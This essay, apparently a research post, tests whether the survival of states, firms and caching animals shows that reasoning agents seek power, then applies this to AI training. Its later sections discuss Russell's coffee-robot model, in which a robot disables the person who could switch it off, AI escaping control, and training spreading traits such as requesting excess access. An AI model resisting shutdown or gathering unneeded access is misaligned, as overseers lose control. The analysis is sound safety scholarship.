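The rulers whose states lasted needed some foresight, but less than the outcome suggests. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), Tilly argued that nobody designed the main parts of the modern state. Treasuries and central administrations were mostly by-products of rulers' efforts to pay for their armies. A king might plan next summer's campaign carefully without intending to build a bureaucracy that would outlast his family.

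### The typical state shrank

Tilly worked from rough counts. Abramson (2017, *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*) mapped all the European states he could identify between 1100 and 1790, including the tiny ones that historical atlases leave out. He counted a territory as a state if it was free of foreign occupation, could collect taxes and had a single executive. Lübeck, for example, enters the data in 1226, when it gained the right to collect taxes and tolls.

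Many of these founders came into being through inheritance rather than ambition. Two brothers split the County of Nassau in 1255, and one half broke into three in 1303. One of those three, Siegen, conquered the other two over the next century.

The median state shrank from about 15,100 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790, or from a little larger than Northern Ireland to a little smaller than Malta. The average state more than doubled in area between 1400 and 1790, from about 33,000 to 71,000 square kilometres, as Tilly's theory would suggest, but a few very large states account for the rise.

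Small states were also more likely to survive. Among states that had already lasted a century, a state at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than a state at the 25th. This disadvantage was about the same before, during and after the spread of cannon and professional armies, even though those changes should have favoured large states.

Abramson thinks small states lasted because they were rich. Venice's revenue in the fifteenth century was 60% higher than France's. Before the mass armies of the French Revolution, a rich city could hire soldiers for a season. Genoa raised 40,000 men in 1295, while France had an army of about 14,000 at the end of the Hundred Years War.

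Rich towns might have produced small states, but small states might also have helped towns grow. To separate the two effects, Abramson divided the map into squares of 10,000 square kilometres and used slow changes in temperature that made land better or worse for growing wheat. He argues that these changes affected the number of states only by changing how many townspeople a square could feed. He estimates that doubling a square's urban population added 0.4 to 0.9 of a state.

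This is evidence that states could survive without a large territory, but much weaker evidence that they could survive without power. Venice controlled more resources than many kingdoms with far more land. Abramson himself complains that scholars confuse scale with power, and that studying only the great powers introduces bias.

Small states did not last long either, by the standards of nations today. Works in Progress' *The entrepreneurial state* reports that the average European state with at least one city survived less than a century. The United Belgian States lasted from January to December 1790, and the Republic of Liège, founded in 1789, lasted two years.

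### Wars killed small states and weddings killed large ones

Cederman and colleagues reanalysed Abramson's maps together with a list of 346 wars between states from 1490 to 1790. They confirmed that large states died more often overall, but found that small states were far more likely than large ones to die during wars. The reverse was true in peacetime, when many deaths came from dynastic unions, in which one family inherited several crowns.

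They also measured how concentrated territory was by squaring each state's share of the total area and adding up the squares. This sum is the chance that two randomly chosen places belong to the same state. It rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790.

This rise can happen even as the typical state shrinks. Suppose ten states each hold a tenth of a continent, which gives an index of 0.1. If one grows to 46% and the rest of the land breaks up into 54 states of 1% each, the index rises to 0.217, although the median state is a tenth of its former size.

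States that had gained territory in earlier wars were less likely to die and tended to gain more in later ones. The link between earlier and later gains nearly disappears when each state is compared with its own past, which suggests that lasting differences between states explain part of it. The link holds up better when each pair of states is compared with its own past.

States also gained power in different ways. War drove most of Prussia's growth, but France gained somewhat more land peacefully than through war between 1490 and the Revolution. The Habsburgs acquired much of their early empire through marriage and later conquered large areas from the Ottomans. The sociologists Philip Gorski and Vivek Swaroop Sharma argue that monarchs cared more about extending their families than extending their territory. If so, some of the most powerful surviving states gained land largely as a side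 effect of their rulers' efforts to advance their families.

### Why leagues of cities lost

In *War, Trade, and State Formation*, Spruyt asks how territorial states displaced empires claiming universal rule, the hope of a united Christendom, and forms of authority based on markets. His earlier book, *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994), compared the kingdom of France with the Italian city-states and the Hansa, a league of northern trading towns.

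The Hansa could raise fleets and armies, but it could not tax its members, and its harshest penalty for a town that refused to pay was expulsion. During its war with Denmark in the 1360s, it couldn't force every town to fight. The Swabian League, another group of towns, fielded more than 12,000 infantry in 1385. Three years later it lost the battle of Döffingen to a smaller force, partly because some forty commissioners had to agree to each manoeuvre.

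Spruyt argued that kings had a further advantage because they could make promises on behalf of all their subjects. Foreign rulers therefore preferred to deal with other sovereigns, and towns and nobles had reasons to copy the arrangement or join it. Selection thus depended partly on neighbours' choices. It favoured states that could control their members and keep their promises to outsiders, and a ruler with modest ambitions could do both. According to Cederman and colleagues, Spruyt also thinks Tilly's account is too Darwinian, because states often survived by bargaining and finding allies instead of arming themselves.

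### Caught between two rivals

*State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004) counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. According to Knowt's study notes on the article, 50 of 202 states died between 1816 and 2003, most of them by violence. That figure is second-hand, and the true total may be higher. A review of Fazal's 2007 book on the subject reports that nearly half of the states that already existed in 1816 have died.

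She found that states lying between two rivals, known as buffer states, were significantly more likely to die, even after she accounted for power and alliances. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Poland is an example from before the period she studied. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided it among themselves in three stages between 1772 and 1795.

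By contrast, the link between a state's power and its survival was weak. If location matters more than strength, then selection among modern states has favoured those with peaceful neighbours, and a survivor's record is poor evidence about its ambitions. A state can't easily change its location, so this selection has little to do with what its government chose.

Violent state deaths almost stopped after 1945. Fazal attributes much of this to a norm against conquest, and warns that conquest could become common again if the norm erodes. Whatever the cause, many states with little ability to defend themselves have survived since then, including Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948. Today's states are therefore survivors of two very different periods, and most of the nearly 200 have existed mostly or entirely in the safer one.

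### Are there enough deaths?

Waltz knew that states rarely die. In 1979 he asked his readers which were more likely to exist in a hundred years: countries such as the United States, the Soviet Union and Uganda, or firms such as Ford, IBM and Massey-Ferguson. He expected the countries to last, perhaps even Uganda. The Soviet Union broke up twelve years later, and Massey-Ferguson now belongs to another company, but he was right that states tend to outlast firms.

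If about 80 states existed at a typical moment between 1816 and 2003, 50 deaths is about one a year for every 300 states, about a twentieth of the rate for listed companies. Suppose half the states guard themselves well and die at 0.25% a year, while the careless half die at 0.5%. After a century the careful states make up only 56% of the survivors, and after four centuries 73%. If companies differed in the same proportion, with death rates of 3.5% and 7%, the careful ones would make up 98% of the survivors after one century.

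Even the 56% figure depends on careful states staying careful. Governments change many times in a century, and a cautious king may have a reckless heir. Winter's condition that success must carry over is harder to meet for a state's foreign policy than for a bakery's pricing rule.

Realists can reasonably reply that competition can work through fear. A government that has watched Poland disappear may build up its army even if no other state dies. Peter the Great remodelled the Russian army during his wars with Sweden, though Russia was never in danger of ceasing to exist. States can also learn from losing provinces or rank. And state deaths were more common in the centuries Tilly studied than they are now.

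But this reply changes what states are evidence for. The rarer state deaths are, the less selection can explain, and the more the explanation depends on governments learning, copying or planning. Governments that plan support the case for instrumental convergence, because a minister who arms her country out of fear is reasoning from goals to means. Governments that merely imitate the strongest army on the continent give it little support. Leaders' records of their reasons can sometimes distinguish the two, which maps and dates of state deaths cannot do.

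### Conquerors who won and conquerors who were ruined

The other objection is that seeking power often destroyed the states that tried it. Napoleonic France, imperial Germany, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan all tried to dominate their regions and lost. Robert Gilpin, a realist himself, argued that each further conquest tends to cost more and bring in less. Armies weaken as they move away from home, and conquerors need garrisons to control the people they conquer.

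Waltz takes these defeats as confirming his theory, which predicts that other states will combine against one that grows too strong. Mearsheimer answers that aggression benefits the aggressor more often than people think. He cites a study in which the side that started the war won 39 of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980. That figure also has a selection problem, because governments prefer to start wars they expect to win. The 62% success rate in these chosen wars could be much higher than the rate for wars in general. Cederman and colleagues also find that large states that started wars usually gained territory, though only for Europe before 1790.

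All four defeated powers still exist, as France, Germany and Japan. Defeat took away their empires and much of their independence for a time, but it didn't remove them from the population of states. Germany and Japan changed course under occupation after 1945, so they adapted rather than being filtered out.

Waltz's prediction fares badly outside modern Europe. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examined eight cases from more than 2,000 years, including ancient China, India and the rise of Rome. It found no general tendency towards balance, and a single power often came to dominate. Daniel Nexon, who reviewed four books on the subject, concludes in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009) that the evidence rules out the stronger versions of the theory.

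Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* compares Europe between 1495 and 1815 with China between 656 and 221 BCE. Both had many warring states and shifting alliances, but in China one state, Qin, conquered all the others. Hui argues that balancing against a conqueror is a burden each threatened state hopes others will bear, so some stay neutral, appease the conqueror or even join it. A conqueror can encourage this by bribing and deceiving its enemies one at a time. It can also lower the cost of expansion by reforming its administration so that newly conquered land funds the next campaign.

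Anyone listing the survivors of that Chinese competition in 220 BCE would have found only Qin, which had sought power ruthlessly. The list would have been no evidence about how many of the original states were equally ruthless. The same problem arises in a market that has room for only one dominant firm. A list made in 200 BCE wouldn't have included Qin, because its dynasty collapsed within fifteen years of its victory and the Han dynasty took over most of what it had built.

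### From states to AI agents

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applies these theories to AI in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025). He lists five conditions under which AI agents would be in a position similar to that of states: they want to preserve themselves, they have no higher authority to protect them, they can harm one another, they are uncertain of one another's intentions, and they are rational and care about the long term. He grants that these conditions may not always hold.

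Most of this argument is about how the situation puts pressure on agents that reason. An agent that couldn't work out that its rivals might attack would feel no such pressure. The argument uses selection mainly to support the first condition, self-preservation. Hendrycks argues that agents that preserve themselves will become more common over time, even if many agents don't do so at first. He also supports this condition with instrumental convergence.

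Using states as evidence for instrumental convergence therefore assumes that AI agents will want to survive, which is one of the things the thesis is supposed to predict. States could still be evidence that agents that want to survive will also want power. That inference is plausible for a small state in early modern Europe with a war on its border, but much less plausible for the modern states in Fazal's data, whose power was a poor predictor of whether they survived.

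Hendrycks gives four situations in which an AI agent might have nobody to protect it. It might have escaped human control, be working for criminals, or be in a society that war or a pandemic has made unstable. It might also advise political leaders or help to run an army, and he thinks such an AI would seek power for the same reasons that states do. This fourth case differs from the others because an adviser can seek power for its government without seeking any for itself, as most human advisers are supposed to.

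Elsewhere he acknowledges limits to the argument, since a robot sent to fetch milk quickly has no time to become rich first, and an agent that grabs power may face retaliation. He suggests that other AI systems could increasingly counter one that sought dominance, as states have sometimes done. The eight cases Wohlforth and colleagues studied are a reason not to rely on this, especially if one system can deal with its rivals separately, as Qin did.

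He proposes changing the conditions, for instance through research that lets AI systems verify one another's intentions, and better defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons. The decline of conquest after 1945 gives this approach some support, because circumstances changed while governments could still reason and people kept whatever appetite for power they had inherited. Historians disagree about whether the new norm, nuclear weapons or American power mattered most.

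## Experiments and records of decisions: do the actors reason about power?

Counts of dead states and closed firms show which states and firms lasted, but not why their leaders acted as they did. To learn whether a minister armed her country because she foresaw an invasion or because her neighbours had armed, researchers have to either change what an actor knows and watch what it does, or read what the actor wrote before the outcome. Biologists and economists have run such experiments, and historians study such records.

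Three tests help separate goal-directed reasoning from habits and inherited urges. The novelty test is whether an actor adjusts sensibly to a situation its ancestors never met, because an inherited routine may fail outside the conditions that shaped it. The stopping test is whether the actor stops gathering a resource that no longer serves it, unlike the simulated agents that starved in their trees. The forecast test is whether it states a forecast, or acts on one by preparing for something that hasn't happened yet.

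An actor can pass any of these tests without reasoning. Trial and error can teach an animal to cope with something new, and the switch that controls lactose digestion in *E. coli* passes the stopping test. People can make up a forecast to justify a decision they have already made. An actor can also reason well and fail a test because it lacks information. The tests are most useful when a rival explanation predicts a different result.

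### A squirrel with nothing to dig

A grey squirrel buries about 3,000 nuts in a season, by one estimate. It digs a hole with its front paws, pushes the nut in with its nose, covers it with soil and leaves, and pats the ground down. Stored food is a small form of power because it gives the squirrel control over a resource that others want. *Fitness consequences of hoarding behaviour in the Eurasian red squirrel* reports that squirrels that recovered many hidden seeds gained weight and were more likely to survive the spring than squirrels that found few.

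The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt reported in 1963 that red squirrels can bury food without having had a chance to learn how. He took five young squirrels from the nest and raised them by hand, with nothing solid to handle until they were eight to ten weeks old. When he first gave them something they could bury, they immediately went through the whole burying sequence. He raised another 13 the same way but gave them no soil to dig. All 13 tried to push the food into the floor with their noses, and three then made the motions of covering it with soil and patting it down.

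These squirrels had never lived through a winter, and if they had understood what burying was for, they would presumably have noticed that the nut was still in plain view. Adults are more flexible about when and where they bury. *The socioeconomics of food hoarding in wild squirrels* (Robin and Jacobs, 2022) describes how wild squirrels adapt their behaviour to reduce the risks of predators and theft. The hand-reared squirrels therefore show only that burying itself needs no plan.

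### Breakfast for a scrub-jay

California scrub-jays, which belong to the crow family, also hide food. In 2007 Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and two colleagues published an experiment testing whether the birds plan for a need they don't yet feel. On six successive mornings they shut each bird in one of two compartments. They gave it breakfast in one and no food for two hours in the other. Every bird could eat freely for the rest of the day. On the sixth evening the researchers gave the birds food to hide and, for the first and only time, let them hide it in both compartments. The birds hid more food in the compartment where they had gone hungry. In a second experiment each compartment offered a different food at breakfast, and the birds tended to store in each one the food it had not offered.

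Because the jays were tested on a single evening, they could not simply have been repeating a choice of compartment that had rewarded them before. Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, takes the result as evidence that scrub-jays can plan for a future need, against an older hypothesis that only humans can prepare for a need they don't currently feel. If he is right, squirrels and jays bury nuts for different reasons.

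The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested a simpler explanation, that jays may tend to store a food in places where they have seldom found it, which spreads their supplies and limits what one thief can take. With this tendency, the jays in Raby's experiment would have behaved as they did without any thought of the next morning.

Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) tried to tell the two explanations apart in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future*. Eurasian jays visited three compartments in rotation, one a day for nine days, and in one version found food every other day. A bird that found food on the first day had the following schedule.

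| Compartment | What the bird found on its three visits | What it should expect next | Who should hide food here |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Food, nothing, food | Nothing, on day 10 | A bird that plans |
| B | Nothing, food, nothing | Food, on day 11 | A bird that evens out its supplies |
| C | Food, nothing, food | Nothing, on day 12 | A bird that plans three days ahead |

Three of the six birds that completed this version did neither and spread their nuts almost evenly. A jay called Quito hid nine nuts in one compartment and eight in each of the others. Two other birds, and to some extent a third, hid food as a bird that evens out its supplies would. A statistical comparison of all six birds gave a probability of 72% to an even spread, 16% to a tendency to even out supplies, and well under 1% to planning. An earlier version with two kinds of food also favoured neither explanation.

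This is weaker evidence against planning than those percentages suggest. Each bird was tested once, and its visits lasted 15 minutes, compared with two hours for Raby's birds. To plan, a bird also had to combine a three-day cycle of compartments with a two-day cycle of food, which Eurasian jays would rarely have to do in the wild. Amodio and colleagues acknowledge that their design may have been able to detect only very large effects.

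A computer model makes the planning interpretation harder to defend. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, simulated jays that never look ahead. Each simulated bird has an inclination to hide each food in each place. The inclination grows slowly while the bird is hungry near a possible hiding place, grows when the bird finds its food again, and shrinks when the food has vanished or spoiled. A bird like this would hide more in the compartment where it had missed breakfast. The model reproduced the results of 28 experiments at least as well as a rival model that replays remembered events to predict what will happen.

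The simulations also show how much luck affects the results of such small studies. Only about half of the runs matched the original results on the most important statistical tests when they had as many simulated birds as there were real ones, compared with 85–90% when they had ten times as many. Brea and colleagues suggest that this may be why another team, which tested six Canada jays, did not find the breakfast effect.

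The jays pass the stopping test only in part, because they can learn which place or food to avoid but keep the urge to hide things. In one experiment, researchers twice moved four birds' caches from one tray to a second, and the birds then began to use the second tray. Jays also learn not to store a food that has always rotted by the time they recover it. But *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* notes that the birds go on hiding food even when recovering it brings no reward, and that they will hide stones when they have no suitable food.

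The most careful evidence of foresight in birds comes from New Caledonian crows. Clayton designed the preregistered experiment with Thomas Suddendorf, a leading sceptic about animal foresight. According to *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (2024), the crows used what they had learned earlier to prepare for several possible futures, and the controls ruled out simpler kinds of learning that earlier ape studies had not. But the same review calls the evidence for planning in animals "highly controversial", so citing a jay's food stores as evidence that animals reason about how to get resources relies on an unsettled claim.

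### Traders who bid at random

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with simple programs in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both name prices and a trade takes place when a bid meets an offer. The programs named prices at random, without learning or trying to make a profit. The only constraint was that no program could pay more than the good was worth to it or sell for less than its cost. With that rule, the market captured close to 100% of the possible gains from trade, about as much as markets with human traders.

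For example, suppose one buyer values a chair at $10 and another at $6, while one seller can make a chair for $2 and another for $8. The best outcome is a single sale, from the $2 seller to the $10 buyer, for a gain of $8. If either of them trades with someone else first, the other two will also trade, and the total gain is $6. Without the budget rule, both sellers would always end up selling, so the gain would always be $6, or 75% of the maximum.

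Now suppose buyers and sellers meet in random pairs. Each buyer bids a random amount up to the chair's value to her, and each seller asks a random amount between his cost and $12. The $10 buyer can bid high and the $2 seller can ask little, so her bid covers his ask 32% of the time. The figure is 13% for the $6 buyer and the $2 seller, and 5% for the $10 buyer and the $8 seller. The best trade therefore comes first about 64% of the time, and the market captures 91% of the possible gain on average, even though nobody in it tries to gain anything.

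Later work has narrowed the result. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reproduced the original findings and showed that they depend crucially on a previously unnoticed rule in Gode and Sunder's market, which cancelled all outstanding bids and offers after every sale, so everyone had to name a new price. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that random traders' prices settle near the level economists predict only in some markets, such as those where supply and demand roughly mirror each other. Sunder (2022), in *Importance of Being Intelligent*, writes that some market outcomes change little with how clever the traders are, while others are sensitive to it.

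The result shows that an efficient market is no evidence that its traders reason, just as traffic on the road with petrol was no evidence that Alchian's drivers had chosen well. It doesn't show that human traders act at random. Efficiency also has little to do with power. Selling the chair to the buyer who values it at $10 produces the same total gain at $3 as at $9, so you can't identify a seller who is very good at getting high prices from the total gain.

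### What managers say they do

Economists have tried to find out whether managers reason by asking them, and have quarrelled over the answers. In 1946 Richard Lester, a labour economist at Princeton, published a survey that asked manufacturers in the American South what determined how many people they employed. Most put demand for their products far ahead of wages. When he asked how they would respond to higher wages, they favoured better management and labour-saving machinery over cutting output. Lester concluded that textbooks were wrong to assume that managers hire until one more worker would bring in no more than the wage.

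Fritz Machlup replied the same year by comparing a manager to a driver overtaking a truck. The driver takes account of the truck's speed, his own speed, the road and the oncoming traffic without measuring or calculating anything, and he might struggle to explain his decision. An economist who did the calculations would still predict fairly well when the driver would pull out. Machlup thought that managers judge costs and revenues by feel in the same way. He put little trust in questionnaires because he thought that managers often explain their prices in terms that sound respectable, such as average cost plus a fair profit.

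Machlup's driver passes the novelty test, since no two overtakings are quite alike and he drops back if the truck speeds up, but he doesn't pass the forecast test in words. So a manager who can't explain a decision may still have reasoned about it. But it is hard to see what questionnaire answer could have counted against Machlup. If managers say that they calculate, they confirm his theory, and if they say that they don't, he can reply that they do it by feel. Alchian could explain the same hiring by the closure of firms that hired too many workers.

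### Profitable practices that nobody used

A better test changes what managers know without changing the rest of the market. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants of large textile firms in India and compared them with plants that did not get the full programme. The consulting covered ordinary practices, such as recording defects, scheduling machine maintenance and tracking yarn stocks. The trial was small, with 17 firms taking part between 2008 and 2011, according to *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, a summary by the research charity IPA.

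Productivity rose by 17% in the first year, as quality and efficiency improved and inventories fell. Within three years the firms that received the advice had opened more plants. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Does Management Matter?*, the firms had often not known that many of these practices existed, or had not appreciated how much they could help.

These firms had survived, and some had grown large, while ignoring a gain that five months of advice could reveal. Competition had not driven them out, because high tariffs kept out foreign cloth and better-run rivals could not easily expand. Owners feared theft and trusted only their families to run plants, so the number of male relatives limited a firm's size. An observer who assumed that the bigger firms were more ambitious or better run could be wrong, because their owners might only have had more male relatives.

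The trial is also some evidence that the managers reason. An owner who thinks a defect log is a waste of paper can rationally choose not to keep one. When consultants supplied the missing information, owners adopted many of the practices, then used the gains to expand. Owners who want more profit and respond to evidence about how to get it would behave this way, but the consultants were also in the plant pressing them to change.

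Textile managers were thinking about profit, and the private papers of firms only occasionally show people thinking about power. In 2008 Mark Zuckerberg wrote in an email that "it is better to buy than compete". In February 2012, shortly before Facebook bought Instagram, his finance chief asked why Facebook would make such a purchase and suggested several reasons, including neutralising a potential competitor. Zuckerberg answered that this was part of it. Within the hour he wrote again that he had not meant Facebook would buy companies to prevent competition. A congressional committee published the emails in 2020.

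The later message may be an honest clarification or a second thought about how the earlier one would read. Either way, people at the firm were comparing ways to deal with a rival that might grow, which is reasoning about power by any ordinary standard. But this is one of the most powerful firms in the world, so we can't infer from the exchange how many others think like this.

### A rich country that held back

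Governments leave much fuller records. In *From Wealth to Power* (1998), Fareed Zakaria asks why the United States took so long to turn its wealth into influence abroad. By the late 1880s it was the world's leading industrial producer, yet its army was smaller than Bulgaria's. Zakaria examined the country's opportunities to expand between 1865 and 1908. Before 1889 it mostly passed them up, and after that it mostly took them.

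Some American leaders wanted to expand the country's territory in the earlier period. William Seward, the secretary of state until 1869, bought Alaska and tried to buy islands in the Caribbean from Denmark, but the Senate never approved the purchase treaty. In 1870 it also rejected President Grant's treaty to annex Santo Domingo, now the Dominican Republic. In 1898 the United States annexed Hawaii and took Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines in its peace treaty with Spain.

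Zakaria's explanation is that a rich nation can have a weak government. After the Civil War, presidents led a small, heavily indebted administration and faced a Congress that could block them. Over the following decades, industrial growth brought a larger federal bureaucracy and a stronger presidency. Leaders could now draw on more of the country's wealth, and they used it abroad. He contrasts this with the view, close to Waltz's, that states expand mainly when they feel insecure. The United States expanded most when it was safe, and in places where resistance was weak.

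On this account, leaders sought more power once it became easy to gain, much as most people would cross the street for the billion-dollar cheque in Carlsmith's example. That supports the idea that reasoning agents pursue power when doing so is easy. But the senators who voted against annexation in 1870 also reasoned about a chance to gain territory, and they concluded that it did not serve their goals. Opponents worried about the expense and about entanglement in a civil war, and many argued from racial prejudice against admitting the island's people as citizens.

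These reasons are good evidence because people gave them while the decision was still open. Reasons given afterwards are weaker evidence, as the American demand for the Philippines shows. In September 1898 President McKinley instructed his negotiators to demand the island of Luzon and mentioned the commercial opportunities. By the end of October he wanted the whole archipelago. The best-known explanation comes from James Rusling, who in 1903, after McKinley's death, published his recollection of a talk McKinley had given to churchmen in 1899. In Rusling's account, McKinley prayed for guidance and concluded that he must take all the islands to educate and Christianise the people. Rusling had also published a very similar story about Lincoln praying before the battle of Gettysburg. The instructions to the negotiators are a more reliable guide to McKinley's reasoning, although official documents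 can also leave out motives.

The stopping test gives the clearest result. In 1904 Theodore Roosevelt faced pressure to take over the Dominican Republic, which could not pay its foreign debts. He wrote that he had about the same desire to annex it as "a gorged boa constrictor might have to swallow a porcupine wrong-end-to". The next year he arranged for Americans to collect the country's customs duties instead. This gave him control over its main source of money and a way to keep European creditors out, without having to govern it. In 1907 he called the Philippines America's "heel of Achilles" because they would be hard to defend against Japan. A leader with a fixed urge for territory would be unlikely to draw these distinctions.

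### Reasoners can be survivors too

Reasoning about power is well documented for American statesmen and for the heads of at least some firms. Managers in general probably reason about profit, with large gaps in what they know, but neither a firm's survival nor an efficient market is evidence that they do. Researchers still dispute whether jays plan ahead, and squirrels can bury nuts without planning.

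Even good evidence that an actor reasons does not rule out a role for selection, because selection may have produced the ability to reason. Suddendorf and Corballis, in *The evolution of foresight*, point out that mechanisms for predicting future situations can give an animal a selective advantage.

Selection of goals is a more serious problem. Suppose 1,000 people found firms and all of them reason perfectly. A hundred want to dominate their industry for its own sake. The other 900 want a comfortable living and correctly conclude that a small firm is the best way to get one. Ten of the hundred end up running giant companies, and none of the 900 do. A historian who read all ten leaders' papers would find honest forecasts, sensible adjustments to new conditions and projects dropped when they stopped paying. All ten would pass every test, even though 90% of the founders reasoned equally well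 and decided to stay small.

Elections can sort politicians in a similar way. American policy changed between 1870 and 1898 without any state disappearing, so the change counts as adaptation if we treat countries as the members of the population. But few of the senators who rejected the annexation of Santo Domingo were still in office by 1898, and voters re-elected McKinley in 1900 over William Jennings Bryan, who campaigned against keeping the Philippines. If we treat politicians as the members, part of the change may be due to selection among people who all had reasons for their views.

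Goal Pursuit would gain support if reasoners with many different goals mostly chose power when they could get it. The records of the powerful can't show this alone, however candid they are. Testing it also requires the records of people who had the same chance and turned it down, such as the senators of 1870 or the three-quarters of founders in Hurst and Pugsley's study who wanted to stay small.

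## How AI training resembles selection and how it differs

The founders and senators in those records all descended from ancestors shaped by natural selection, and AI systems did not. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article, LeCun and Zador argue that this difference makes an AI takeover unlikely. They say that intelligence evolved in animals because it helped them survive and breed. AI systems never went through that process, they argue, so these systems have no survival instinct, and people can put their intelligence to whatever use they choose. To support their claim that intelligence alone creates no urge to dominate, they cite Asian elephants. The females are very intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight because only the strongest can mate.

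### A robot that fetches coffee

The computer scientist Stuart Russell objected with a simple mathematical model in the public exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In the model, a robot earns reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, even though it has "no built-in survival instinct" and no desire for power.

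Suppose the coffee is worth one point and the person has a 1% chance of switching the robot off. The robot earns 0.99 points on average if it leaves the button alone and 1 point if it presses it. LeCun replied that nobody would be stupid enough to build such a machine without safeguards, just as nobody builds cars without brakes. A penalty of 0.05 points for pressing the button would work, because pressing would then earn only 0.95. But if the chance of a switch-off rises to 10%, leaving the button alone earns 0.90 and the robot presses it. A much larger penalty would prevent this if the designers had thought of the button. Zador suggested that a very powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of harming anyone. Russell answered that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off.

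LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, and that people can correct a bad objective. He cited Facebook, his employer, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought the example supported his own side, because Facebook had originally given a system with billions of users the wrong objective. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who tried to summarise the dispute, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not.

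Russell's robot needs a fixed goal, the ability to find the best plan and a way to stop people from interfering. It doesn't need ancestors or rivals, so LeCun and Zador's point about evolution counts against the prediction that AI systems will inherit an urge for power, but not against the prediction that they will reason their way to seeking it.

Real systems may not resemble the robot. Developers train a modern language model rather than writing a single goal into it, and what it comes to pursue depends on that training. Training changes the model's behaviour much as natural selection changes a population.

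### Reward in place of offspring

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of human writing, a stage called pretraining. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks many times, and a grader, often automated, scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the model's internal settings to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

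The simplest mathematical version has a single choice that the model faces again and again. Let π be the probability of some behaviour, r its reward and r̄ the average reward over everything the model might do. Under a method called natural policy gradient, which judges the size of an adjustment by how much it changes behaviour,

rate of change of π = π × (r − r̄).

To see why, give each behaviour a score θ and make its probability π proportional to e^θ. The method raises each θ at a rate equal to that behaviour's reward r. Log π is θ minus the log of the sum of e^θ over all behaviours, and the log of that sum rises at a rate equal to the average reward r̄. So log π changes at the rate r − r̄, which is the same as the equation above.

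Biologists call this the replicator equation. There, π is the share of a population that belongs to some type, r is the average number of surviving offspring its members leave, and r̄ is the average for the whole population. A behaviour that receives more reward than average becomes more common in a model's answers, just as a type that leaves more offspring than average becomes more common in a population.

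Suppose a model can do only two things, one with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0, and at first chooses the better one 10% of the time. The odds of the better choice start at 1 to 9 and grow in proportion to e^t, where t is training time. After five time units they are about 16.5 to 1, so the model makes the better choice 94% of the time. This happens without the model being told why the choice is better, and it need not be able to work out the reason.

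The match is exact only for the natural policy gradient. The plain policy gradient adjusts the score of a rare behaviour more slowly because the model seldom tries it. If the better choice starts at 1% instead of 10%, it takes about one and a half times as long to reach 94% under the natural method and almost four times as long under the plain one. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a similar simple model to illustrate such "rich-get-richer dynamics". Real training is also noisy. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi point out that replicator dynamics, traditionally used to analyse several agents learning together, average away the randomness of exploration and training updates.

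The equation could also produce Russell's button-pressing without any planning. If a robot sometimes presses the button at random, and the person switches it off 1% of the time, it earns 0.01 points more when it presses. That is a hundredth of the advantage in the last example, so the habit takes 500 time units instead of five to grow from 10% to 94%. If the robot never presses the button during training, π is zero and stays there, whereas a planner could press the button the first time it saw one. Alchian's travellers had the same limitation, since nobody could end up on a road that nobody had tried. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* extends this limitation to motives, because the reward can only evaluate what the model explores.

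### Traits that nobody rewarded

Training can also spread behaviour that earns nothing in itself. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive Price's equation for reinforcement learning. The members of the population are pairs of a prompt and an answer, and an answer's "offspring" are its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. These ratios always average 1, so the w̄ in the earlier formula disappears:

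change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz).

For a trait visible in the answer itself, the second term is zero, because a flattering answer is just as flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. The trait therefore becomes more common only if answers with it gain probability. Suppose 20% of a model's answers ask for more computer access than the task needs, and these answers score well for some reason. If a training step multiplies their probability by 1.3 and that of the others by 0.925, their share rises to 26%, whether or not the extra access caused the high scores. Soubki and colleagues call traits that spread without contributing to the score "hitchhiker traits".

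The researchers tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. In all but one run, each prompt contained a hint, such as a remark that another person had suggested option D. The hints were correct between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. After 100 training steps, the models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The sum of the covariances closely matched the change they measured directly.

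The habit of following hints is easy to understand, since a hint that is right half the time is better than a guess among four options. But it shows how a model can learn to defer to people from a grader that only checked its answers. A habit of collecting access or money could spread in the same way. The equation would measure that spread equally well whether or not the model had considered why access is useful.

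### Breeding is a closer comparison than rivalry

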